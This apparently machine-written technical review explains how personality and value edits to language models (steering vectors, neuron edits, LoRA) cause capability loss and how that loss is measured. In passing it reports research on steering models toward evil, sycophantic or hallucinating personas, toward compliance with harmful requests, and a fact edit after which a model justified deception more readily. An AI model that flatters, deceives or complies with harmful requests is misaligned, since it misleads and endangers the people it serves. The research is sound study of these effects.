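# Capability loss from editing personality traits and values in language models

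## How traits and values are edited, and which abilities can suffer

A language model's personality is the set of dispositions its answers show across many questions, such as how sociable, anxious, warm or careful they sound. Researchers and developers change these dispositions on purpose. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, list role-playing, games and therapeutic settings among the uses, and safety researchers want models that are more honest or flatter their users less. The simplest way to change a disposition is through the prompt. The alternative is to edit the model itself, by altering either its weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs).

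Editing a model's traits or values sometimes causes an unintended drop in its abilities, called capability loss. The edited model may solve fewer mathematics problems, recall fewer facts, ignore instructions or produce incoherent text. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, probably because editing requires access to a model's internals.

### Traits and values

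Most studies take their traits from the Big Five, the most widely used classification of personality in psychology. Each trait is a scale with two ends. The descriptions below combine those in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) with those that Courtis and Hu (2026) gave to the language models that judged their results in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*.

- Openness: inventive, curious and drawn to abstract ideas, as against cautious and dogmatic.
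- Conscientiousness: organised, dependable and attentive to detail, as against sloppy and careless.
- Extraversion: sociable, assertive and energetic, as against reserved and solitary.
- Agreeableness: cooperative, trusting and generous, as against unreliable and boastful.
- Neuroticism: nervous, moody and quick to react to stress, as against secure and confident.

When applied to a language model, personality traits and values describe the text it writes. Deng and colleagues wrote questions about everyday dilemmas that people at opposite ends of a trait would answer differently. Usually, a second language model rates the answers for the trait.

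A value, such as honesty or compassion, is a disposition with a moral side, and values overlap with personality traits. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) describes agreeable people as compassionate, kind and trustworthy, and other descriptions of agreeableness include being straightforward. Editing a model to be more compassionate may therefore change it in much the same way as editing it to be more agreeable.

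### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one: a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA-3-8B. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out (leaving aside a rescaling step):

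h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

Since the stream is a running sum, an experimenter can add a vector between two layers, and the later layers will process it just as they process the output of the earlier ones. This makes steering easy, but it is also a reason to expect side effects, because the same few thousand numbers carry everything else the model has computed about the text. Izawa and colleagues point to knowledge, spatial and temporal concepts, and truthfulness as information intertwined in the stream.

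### Edits to activations

The most common edit adds a steering vector. To build one, researchers run the model on text that shows a lot of the trait and text that shows little, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract the low-trait average from the high-trait one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the answer letter at the end, so the subtraction cancelled most of what was unrelated to the behaviour. Izawa and colleagues instead asked the model 20 questions under five pairs of standing instructions, one in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in the 200 answers.

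The edit itself is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. Suppose that activations had only three numbers, that high-trait text gave an average of (1.4, 0.2, 0.1), and that low-trait text gave (1.0, 0.0, 0.5). The steering vector is the difference, v = (0.4, 0.2, −0.4). Take a token whose activation is h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). At strength 1 the result is

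(2.0, −1.0, 0.5) + 1 × (0.4, 0.2, −0.4) = (2.4, −0.8, 0.1)

and at strength 5 it is

(2.0, −1.0, 0.5) + 5 × (0.4, 0.2, −0.4) = (4.0, 0.0, −1.5)

The first result still resembles the original. In the second, one number has become zero and another has changed sign, because the added vector (length 3.0) is longer than the original activation (about 2.3). This gives an intuition for the link between strength and damage. A negative α subtracts the trait, so at −1 the same token's activation becomes (1.6, −1.2, 0.9).

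The value of α means little outside the study that reports it, because its effect depends on the length of v, the layer and how many tokens receive the addition. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours and added them at every position after the user's prompt.

Neuron edits work inside the feed-forward networks. A neuron, in the definition of Deng and colleagues, is a single unit that computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and passes it through a non-linear function; it counts as active when the result is above zero. They prompted a model to answer as, say, an extravert and then as an introvert, and recorded on what share of the generated tokens each neuron was active. A neuron active on 40% of the extravert's tokens and 25% of the introvert's has a difference of 15 percentage points. Anything above 10 points marks a neuron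 as belonging to the high end of the trait, and anything below −10 as belonging to the low end. To make the model more extraverted, they changed each neuron's value n by a rule with three cases:

- high-end neurons: n′ = n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ)
- low-end neurons: n′ = min(0, n), which removes any positive activation
- all other neurons: no change

The strength of the increase is γ, which is set to 1.4. The term a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's ordinary activation, and it keeps the increase proportional to the neuron's normal activity. The function f(δ) gives more weight to neurons with a larger difference δ. In LLaMA-3-8B, the procedure selects around 20,000 neurons per trait, roughly 4% of the total.

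Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, suspected that many of those neurons have little to do with personality. Their method keeps a neuron only if the gap between its average activation on high-trait and low-trait text is large relative to its normal variation and also among the largest 0.5% of such gaps in absolute terms. This leaves between 1,000 and 1,500 neurons per trait, each with its own entry in a steering vector v. The edit is again h′ = h + αv, applied inside the feed-forward networks, with nearly every entry of v set to zero.

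Feature steering starts from the observation that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in an activation, rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers of which nearly all are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. Its training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + penalty × (sum of the list's entries)

where the penalty forces most entries to zero. Each entry is a feature, ideally with one recognisable meaning, and each has its own direction in the residual stream. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that were active far more often on sentences from one end of a Big Five trait than on matching sentences from the other. They then steered with each candidate at strengths from −5 to 5 and kept only those that moved the model's answers steadily along the trait.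 The second step matters because a feature that responds to extraverted text in the input does not always produce extraverted text in the output. Their steering vector is the chosen feature's direction multiplied by the largest activation observed for that feature in training. Courtis and Hu combine several features, adding those that go with the trait and subtracting those that go with its opposite.

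### Edits to weights

Activation steering stops when the experimenter stops adding the vector. A weight edit stays in the model. The oldest form is fine-tuning: further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, which can shift every weight by a small amount. If W is one of the model's weight matrices and ΔW the change that training made to it, then

W′ = W + sΔW

describes the edited matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning has s = 1. Setting s to 0 restores the original, 0.5 applies half the change, and −1 applies it in reverse. Whether half the change in weights yields half the change in trait is something that only an experiment can settle.

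Storing a full ΔW takes as much space as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as ΔW. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A eight rows, the adapter has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. The product BA can be merged into the weights, so that the model runs no slower, and subtracted again later. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant that they write as α/r. Their α is a training setting and has nothing to do with steering strength.)

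Trait studies use both kinds of training. Deng and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter to compare with their neuron edit and regarded it as the upper limit of what the neuron edit could achieve. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same questions they had used to build their steering vectors. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while building a vector took less than five minutes on one.

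Targeted updates change a selected part of the weights or remove a selected part of an earlier change. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) splits an existing adapter's weight change, ΔW, into a component along persona-related directions and a remainder, then deletes the persona component. This requires no retraining because a LoRA update is a simple sum. For comparison, the experiment also deletes a random component of the same size.

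The two formulas differ in a way that can affect how much ability the model loses. A plain steering vector adds the same αv to every token it reaches, whether the text is a chat about weekend plans or an algebra problem. A weight edit changes the output Wx to Wx + sΔWx, so the added term depends on the input x. In principle, training could find a change that is large for the chat and close to zero for the algebra, but this isn't guaranteed, particularly if the training examples contain only chat.

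### The abilities at stake

Four abilities recur in this literature: knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and fluency. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, sorted their tests along similar lines, although they left out fluency and measured knowledge with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The tests that matter most for trait edits are these:

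| Ability | Test | What the test involves |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences and humanities |
| Knowledge | TriviaQA | Factual questions with short written answers |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems in words; 1,319 in the test set |
| Reasoning | BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Varied problems that take several steps to solve |
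| Instruction following | IFEval | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length |
| Fluency | Perplexity | How improbable a model finds the generated text |
| Fluency | Coherence score | A language model's rating of how clear and sensible an answer is |

The first five have right answers, or at least conditions a program can check. TriviaQA answers are usually scored by both exact match, which requires the same string as the reference answer, and F1, which gives credit for overlapping words.

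A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Izawa and colleagues steer a model, collect its answers and compute their perplexity under the same model without steering. A high value means the original model would have been unlikely to write that text. To measure coherence, they have GPT-4.1-mini rate the answers from 0 to 100, considering clarity, fabricated content and confusion. Zheng and colleagues similarly have GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 10. None of these tests detects every kind of damage.

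An edited model's score is meaningful only when compared with the same model's score without the edit, because unedited models differ widely. Chen and colleagues found that unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct solved 72% of GSM8K, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 14%. An edit could therefore lower the first model's score by 20 percentage points, but the second's by at most 14.

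### Changes in other traits and in refusal

Editing one trait can also change others, a side effect that often appears in the same studies and is easy to confuse with capability loss. Courtis and Hu describe the traits as correlated with one another, which makes it hard to shape several at once. Zhang and colleagues found that steering a single personality feature also shifted related behaviour, in ways that mostly fit human psychology. A model that becomes calmer as well as more sociable has changed in character without losing any skill.

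An edit can also change how often a model refuses requests, which researchers tend to treat as a problem of its own. Panickssery and colleagues built a separate steering vector for refusal, and *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter to keep a model's handling of harmful and harmless prompts the same whichever trait accompanies them. A change in the refusal rate doesn't by itself show whether the model can still do arithmetic. But when an edited model refuses a benchmark question, the scoring program will record a wrong answer, even though the model may still be able to solve the problem.

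## How a capability loss is measured, and what the tests miss

To measure capability loss, a researcher tests the unedited model on a set of questions, applies the edit, and asks the same questions again with the same prompts and scoring program. The difference between the two scores is the apparent capability loss. It can mislead even if the program marks every answer correctly. The questions are only a sample of those the researcher could have asked, so part of the difference may be due to chance. Any edit of that size might also have hurt the model, whatever trait it changed.

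### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool and works out how much a score would vary from one draw to the next. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For 500 questions at 70% accuracy this gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 66% to 74%.

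If the edited model had answered a different 500 questions, both scores would have a standard error of 2.05 points, and the standard error of their difference would be √(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points. A loss would have to exceed 5.7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Using the same questions reduces the error because both versions of the model tend to find the same questions hard. If the draw happens to include many hard ones, both scores fall, and the subtraction removes most of the shared bad luck. The standard error of a paired difference is

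√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · r · SE₁ · SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' marks, question by question. With r = 0.5 the error in the example falls from 2.9 points to 2.05, and with r = 0.9 it falls to 0.9.

Suppose the unedited model gets 350 of 500 questions right and the edited one gets 335, a loss of 3 percentage points. If the edit made 25 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the paired standard error is 1.2 points, and the loss is about two and a half times that. If it instead made 90 right answers wrong and 75 wrong answers right, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the same loss could easily be chance. Both counts are worth reporting alongside the difference, because the difference alone doesn't show that the second edit changed far more of the model's answers.

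Some answers would have changed without any edit, because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the comparison is unpaired. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects even larger gains when the two models are similar, as a model and its mildly edited version normally are.

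Many researchers avoid random answers by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. Miller advises against this unless they want to measure the model at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance due to the choice of questions. In his example of a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, that variance triples.

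A simple check, called a null test, is to test the unedited model twice. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test adapted from Kaplan's work on changes that make models run faster. It also includes equivalence tests, which matter for any claim that an edit is harmless. Failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that there was no loss, particularly with few questions. The researcher has to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2 points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

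These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that they are far from independent in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same problem arises when an experiment on traits asks a model the same few questions many times.

### Control edits

A reliable loss may still have little to do with the trait. Suppose steering a model towards extraversion lowers its GSM8K score by 6 points, and adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens lowers it by 4. Only about 2 points of the loss are then specific to extraversion. The other 4 come from pushing the activations that far in an arbitrary direction. One random vector may be unusually harmful or harmless, so it is better to try several and report the spread.

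In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given trait direction, so it carries almost none of the trait. But activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and later layers may be insensitive to a direction the model rarely uses. Using a random vector as the control could therefore make editing the trait seem to reduce capability more than it does. A stricter control would use the same high-trait and low-trait texts, shuffle their labels, compute the difference in average activations as before, and rescale it to the length of the trait vector.

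For a weight edit, the equivalent control is a neutral adapter. It has the same rank and training settings as the trait adapter and is trained on the same questions, but with answers in the model's ordinary manner. Any loss it causes comes from the further training itself. The comparison matters because a model can lose skills simply from training on short, chatty answers.

The opposite trait is another useful control. Subtracting a steering vector shifts the activations the same distance as adding it, but in the opposite direction. If both shifts reduce capability equally, the size of the shift is probably the cause, but if only one does, size can't be the whole explanation. Researchers who fine-tuned models to be warmer also trained cold versions, which allows a similar comparison.

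### When benchmark scores stay level and the text collapses

Izawa and colleagues tested whether standard benchmarks detect the damage that steering does to a model's writing. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts to seem knowledgeable), humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist who expects effort to fail). They added each persona's steering vector to the residual stream at one layer, in both directions and at a range of strengths. At each setting, the model answered 20 new questions under each of the ten standing instructions used to build the vector, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the 200 answers for trait expression and coherence. They ran this five times and averaged the scores.

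| Measure | Change as steering strength increased |
|---|---|
| Coherence score | Fell steeply, and sooner when the vector amplified the persona |
| MMLU | Moved by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating |
| IFEval | Fell modestly, and only at strengths where coherence had already collapsed |
| Perplexity in Qwen | Rose about equally in both directions, unlike the loss of coherence |
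| Perplexity in Llama | Rose mostly when the vector amplified the persona, roughly in step with the loss of coherence |

On MMLU alone, five of the six edits appeared to cause no capability loss. Even with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a single score near 70% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a change of 0.5% is barely distinguishable from none. Yet some of the steered answers had become unreadable. When the Qwen model was steered strongly toward humor and asked how to recycle household items, it soon produced little but the word "like".

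That answer also suggests why the other two measures missed the collapse. Many IFEval conditions concern surface features of the text, such as a minimum length, which a rambling answer can still meet. Repetition can lower perplexity, because after twenty repetitions of a word the unsteered model assigns a high probability to another.

Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell at smaller strengths and more steeply when they added a vector than when they subtracted it. With subtraction, coherence began to fall only once they had suppressed the trait excessively. This difference appeared for all six personas and in both models. Their explanation is that amplification forces the model towards text it would rarely write, while suppression mostly returns it to ordinary answers. Since the added and subtracted vectors have the same length, the result is good evidence that the loss of coherence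 doesn't depend only on the size of the change.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The thousand answers at each setting come from only 20 questions, so the coherence scores are less precise than they would be with a thousand different questions. Also, the models wrote the judged answers at temperature 1 but took MMLU and IFEval at temperature 0. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token, so a damaged model may avoid mistakes it would make when sampling. Some of the gap between coherence and IFEval could therefore come from the difference in temperature rather than the tests.

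Izawa and colleagues then looked for a less damaging place to steer. The attention part of each layer consists of several parallel units called heads. The team measured how much each head contributed to the persona direction in its layer's output. In each model, the same three heads contributed most for nearly every persona. These heads were in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, though hallucination in Qwen depended on three heads in layer 19. Switching off the high-scoring heads in Qwen's most influential layers made a prompted persona fade, while switching off randomly chosen heads did not.

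To compare places to steer, they calculated the average trait score that each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. When Qwen was instructed to be serious and steered toward the humorous persona, the usual method of steering the residual stream after the feed-forward network reached 17.8 out of 100, while steering only the three heads reached 60.7. Across the six personas and both directions, steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

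The advantage on benchmarks is less clear. Izawa and colleagues write that steering the three heads also preserved MMLU and IFEval scores best, except when it amplified the harmful personas. But in their plot captions, they describe steering the residual stream as better on both tests whenever it amplified a persona, with no exception for harmless ones. The safest conclusion is that steering the three heads protects coherence, and that it also protects knowledge and instruction following when the aim is to suppress a trait. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the output of a single attention layer raised the trait to its maximum without lowering coherence, so collapse is not inevitable in every model.

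### Single-letter answers

MMLU can miss this kind of damage because it usually requires only a one-letter answer. Suppose the unedited model gives the correct letter a probability of 90%, and the edit lowers that to 40%, with 20% on each of the three wrong letters. A program that scores the most probable letter will mark the model correct both times, though the model has become much less certain.

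Measuring the probability directly would reveal the change. Miller recommends this because it removes sampling noise. In his example, it cuts the variance of a score by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer. But it still tests only a single token, and damage has more chances to appear in a long answer. If each token had a 1% chance of derailing the text for good, a one-letter answer would be intact 99% of the time and a 300-token answer only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Real errors aren't independent like this, and they may well be worse, since the model generates each new token from text that includes its earlier mistakes.

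The length of the answer also affects how much steering takes place. When an experimenter adds the vector only while the model is responding, the vector acts on one position in a one-letter answer and hundreds in an essay. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore evidence that the model can still select the right fact, but little evidence that it can explain that fact in a paragraph. Using more benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In work on steering vectors, Raj found that a model could score well on the benchmarks a method protected and still lose capabilities elsewhere.

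### Failed answer formats

Scoring programs can also exaggerate a loss. Most extract the answer from a particular place, such as the first letter of the response or the last number. A model steered towards extraversion might begin with "Great question!" before choosing B, or finish a correct calculation with "that deserves 3 cheers". The program would find no valid letter in the first response and take 3 as the answer to the second, so the score would fall as if the model had lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

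It helps to split the score into two parts:

accuracy = share of answers the program can read × accuracy among those answers

Suppose accuracy drops from 70% to 56% after an edit, and the scoring program could read every answer before the edit but only 80% of them afterwards. Accuracy among the readable answers is still 70% (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56), so the whole 14-point drop may be due to formatting. This isn't conclusive, because the unreadable answers could belong to the harder questions. Reading a sample of them, or rescoring all the answers with a more tolerant program, would help settle it.

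On a test with four options, a score well below 25% is another warning sign. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, so a much lower score points to unreadable answers, refusals or a strong preference for a wrong option. If the prompt asked for a particular format, failing to follow it is still a capability loss, but it's a loss of instruction following and needs a different remedy from lost knowledge.

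### What coherence scores can get wrong

Asking a language model to rate full answers avoids both problems but introduces other errors. The instructions that Izawa and colleagues gave their judge are inconsistent. They allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent, such as something a mean person might say, but the description of a score of 100 requires an answer with "no hallucinations". A model steered to invent facts can therefore lose coherence points for showing the trait that the experimenters wanted.

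The judge also seems to have marked down the loser persona for being in character. In one sample, a user has missed a deadline and asks what to tell the team. With the persona's instructions but no steering, the model's answer scored 89.5 for coherence. At a steering strength of 1, the model blamed unforeseen delays and suggested hoping for better luck next time. This answer was poor advice but fluent and relevant, and it scored 70.8. At a strength of 2.5, the text rambled and scored 37.1. A drop in coherence can therefore reflect both a change of character and a loss of ability, and the score doesn't show how much of each.

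To check the judge, Izawa and colleagues asked three people to choose the more coherent answer in each of a set of pairs. Their choices matched the judge's 91.7% of the time. Each pair contained one answer scored above 80 and one scored between 10 and 30, so the result shows that the judge can detect a collapse, but not that it can distinguish a 60 from an 80, where a moderate loss would appear. Agreement was lowest, at 80%, for the evil and loser personas, but with ten pairs per persona this is weak evidence of a bias against unpleasant characters.

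Style may also affect coherence scores. The researchers noticed that low-scoring answers often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. An excited character may write that way and still be coherent.

Researchers can estimate these errors by prompting the unedited model to play the same character and having the judge score its answers. If a model prompted to be pessimistic scores 70 and the model steered to be pessimistic also scores 70, the judge detects no capability loss from steering.

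### An automated search for side effects

Benchmarks and coherence scores can find only the kinds of damage that someone thought to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a search that doesn't need a list of expected problems. It works in three steps:

1. The original and the changed model both respond to the same prompts in free text. One set of prompts covers 135 categories of attitude and personality, including neuroticism and extraversion.
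2. For each category, a language model reads 20 responses from each version and describes how they differ.
3. A second language model receives that description and new responses without knowing which version wrote them. It rates how well each response fits one version or the other. A description counts as validated if it helps to tell the versions apart more often than chance would allow, after a correction for the large number of descriptions tested.

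The team first checked the method on differences they had introduced. They prompted a Gemini model to adopt 36 personas in turn, and the search recovered the persona in every run, even from prompts about other subjects.

They then applied it to Llama 3 8B after a targeted weight edit that changed ten facts. The edit looked successful by the usual test, as the average score on the altered facts rose from 0.36 to 0.98. In single-token personality tests, where the model had to say yes or no to statements about itself, the probabilities moved by only about 0.015 on average. Yet the search validated an average of 41 differences across the 135 categories.

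On neuroticism prompts, the original model wrote sympathetic first-person accounts of distress, while the edited one wrote in a clinical voice, with diagnoses and named psychological scales, even though the probability of a yes had changed by only 0.005. On extraversion prompts, where the change was equally small, the edited model gave users labels such as "social anxiety" and offered survey questions. It also brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which were unrelated to the prompts. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question about where someone lived when he died, so that edit had probably affected responses on other subjects. The edited model also justified deception and harm more readily.

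A model that drifts off the subject has lost capability, while one that takes on a clinical tone has only changed its manner. The search reports both as differences, so a person has to decide which ones matter.

The choice of prompts also affects which losses a test finds. Pope and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The personality prompts produced no validated differences. Prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people, religions and professions produced about ten, which described blanks, vague answers and more factual errors. None mentioned Harry Potter, so the training had damaged knowledge outside its target. Only one of the three sets of prompts reliably revealed this damage.

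Pope and colleagues did not test a trait edit. Their third case was a model trained on another model's reasoning, so the evidence that single-token tests miss side effects comes from other kinds of change. The responses were only 112 tokens long, and the search could miss rare failures. The number of findings also depends on the judge. For the edited facts, the search averaged 29 validated differences across the three sets of prompts with the main judge, but 14 and 17 with two others. The search is better suited to finding problems to test properly than to measuring how large they are.

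## Why the loss grows with the strength of the edit

Doubling the strength of an edit can more than double the damage. One explanation is that a trait edit pushes the model consistently towards the trait on relevant questions, but in arbitrary directions on everything else. The arbitrary pushes mostly cancel out only while they are small. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two theorems about activation steering. Under their assumptions, the trait at first rises in proportion to the steering strength, while the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly falls with the square of the strength.

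### Linear gain

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by e, or about 2.7. Wolf and colleagues add steering vectors of equal length at several layers, with a common strength α, and make three assumptions about the effect on the last layer:

1. The activation there moves by a distance proportional to α.
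2. On questions about the trait, this movement raises the logit of every answer that shows the trait relative to every answer that doesn't, by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance.
3. On unrelated questions, the movement changes the logits of the likely answers at random, without favouring the correct one.

Let B be the probability of an answer that shows the trait minus the probability of one that doesn't, so that B runs from −1 to 1. Since the relevant logits shift in proportion to α, steering multiplies the odds of the trait by at least e^(gα) for some constant g. Converting odds back into B gives

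B ≥ tanh(½gα + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the value without steering. (The published theorem omits the ½ that appears in its proof, which affects the scale but not the shape.)

Suppose g = 1 and B₀ = −0.5, so a quarter of the answers show the trait. At strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, B is at least −0.05, 0.42, 0.74 and 0.90. The first two steps raise this lower bound by almost the same amount. Later steps add less because at most 100% of answers can show the trait.

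A rarer trait needs a stronger edit. In this example, a strength of 1.1 is enough to make half of the answers show the trait. If only 0.5% of answers had shown it at the start, reaching half would take a strength of 5.3 under the formula, and the loss of capability at that strength could be severe.

### Quadratic loss

Take an invented question to which the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and each of two wrong answers 10%. Steering raises the logit of one wrong answer by x relative to the correct one and lowers the other by x. The new probability of the correct answer is

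0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1eˣ + 0.1e⁻ˣ)

The exponential curve bends upwards, so the first wrong answer gains more than the second loses. More precisely, eˣ + e⁻ˣ is always at least 2 + x². The model loses 2.0 percentage points at x = 0.5, 7.8 at x = 1, and 28.5 at x = 2. Because x is proportional to α, doubling α roughly quadruples the loss.

On a single question, steering might instead raise both wrong answers, causing a loss from the start, or lower both, improving the score. Assumption 3 makes these linear effects cancel across many questions. It also means that random changes tend to help on questions where the model strongly favours a wrong answer, since they weaken whichever answer is dominant. The quadratic loss is therefore largest for a model that was confident and correct, and zero for one that was already guessing.

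The general theorem allows for any number of wrong answers:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + ½k²α²))

P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, and k measures how much random change each unit of strength causes. The factor c, which is at most one half, allows for an uneven split between the wrong answers that gain and those that lose.

### A loss budget

Weak edits therefore reduce capability little relative to how much they change the trait. In an invented example, steering at strength α raises a trait score by 10α points and lowers benchmark accuracy by 2α² points.

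| Steering strength (α) | Gain in trait | Loss of accuracy | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 1.7 |

A developer who can accept a loss of 3 points solves 2α² = 3, which gives a strength of α = √1.5, or about 1.22, and a gain of about 12.2 points. Accepting a loss of 6 points would raise the gain to only about 17.3 points. Halving the strength halves the gain but cuts the loss by three-quarters.

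### Where the theorem stops holding

The theorem gives an upper limit on performance that is loose at small strengths. With P₀ = 70% and c at its largest value of one half, the limit at a strength of zero is 82%, 12 points above the model's actual score. The limit drops below 70% only once kα exceeds 1.41. Wolf and colleagues fitted values of k between 0.33 and 0.66 to their data, which puts this threshold at a strength between 2.1 and 4.3. Under the theorem, a weaker edit can leave the score unchanged or even improve it, so the case for a quadratic loss near zero depends on the averaging argument and on experiments.

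At large strengths, assumption 1 fails because the last layer's activation stops moving in proportion to α. The loss on a multiple-choice test also normally has to level off as accuracy nears the rate of guessing. Wolf and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the limit on average accuracy approaches 1/N for questions with N options. In their proof, the model becomes certain of an arbitrary answer, which is correct on average once in N questions, although they describe the model as uniformly random.

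Long answers are another problem. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem by applying it to each token in turn, and the loss is still quadratic at first. But the extended result holds only with a probability of at least 1 − 2N/T, where N is now the number of tokens in the answer and T is the number of likely candidates for each token. They suggest a T of around 10, which makes this lower bound zero or less for answers of five tokens or more. They also give a looser bound, in which the probability of the whole answer is at most that of any single token in it.

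Assumption 3 is also questionable for some traits. A vector for conscientiousness might affect how carefully a model works through a math problem, and a vector for honesty might affect how readily it gives an answer it believes to be false. These effects would not be random with respect to the correct answer, so capability could rise or fall in direct proportion to the strength of the edit.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, its chat version and Llama 3.1 8B. Their steering targeted racism and compliance with harmful requests, rather than Big Five traits. They measured the probability of the correct letter on 100 MMLU questions in each of three subjects. This probability was highest near zero strength and fell towards 25%, the level expected from guessing, as they steered harder in either direction. The chat model's scores on the HumanEval programming problems had a similar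 peak. At a strength of 2.5, the steered behaviour had gone from mostly absent to mostly present, while the loss on MMLU was still modest.

They also checked the assumptions directly. For the ten most likely tokens on MMLU questions, the changes in logits relative to the correct answer followed a roughly normal distribution, and their spread grew in proportion to α. From this spread they estimated k at 0.1 to 0.4, mostly below the 0.33 to 0.66 needed to fit the scores. Since the formula squares k, an estimate half the true value predicts a quarter of the loss. The theory's predictions roughly matched the shape of the loss curve, but they would have been a poor guide to how much ability these models would lose.

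### Activations outside their normal region

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss differently. While a model processes ordinary text, its activations occupy only a small part of the possible space. The paper calls this part the activation manifold. The later layers have been trained to process activations from this region, so they become unreliable when a strong edit moves activations outside it.

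To separate the change of trait from the damage, Xu and colleagues compare two prepared answers to the same question, one with the trait and one with its opposite. If the model gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, then

preference = ln(p₊ / p₋)

utility = ln((p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋))

Suppose an edit raises the probability of the answer with the trait from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of the other answer from 0.5 to 0.1. Preference rises from −0.51 to 1.39, because the answer with the trait is now four times as likely as the other. Utility falls from 1.39 to 0, because the combined probability of the two answers drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The definitions assume that a model's preference for the trait is independent of its ability to produce a sensible answer.

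Unlike a benchmark score, utility in this sense would fall if the model gave an equally good answer in different words. It is closer to fluency and instruction following than to knowledge or reasoning, and Xu and colleagues did not test those last two separately.

They apply the same measures to steering, LoRA adapters and fine-tuning of selected weights by writing all of them in one form:

next h = (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

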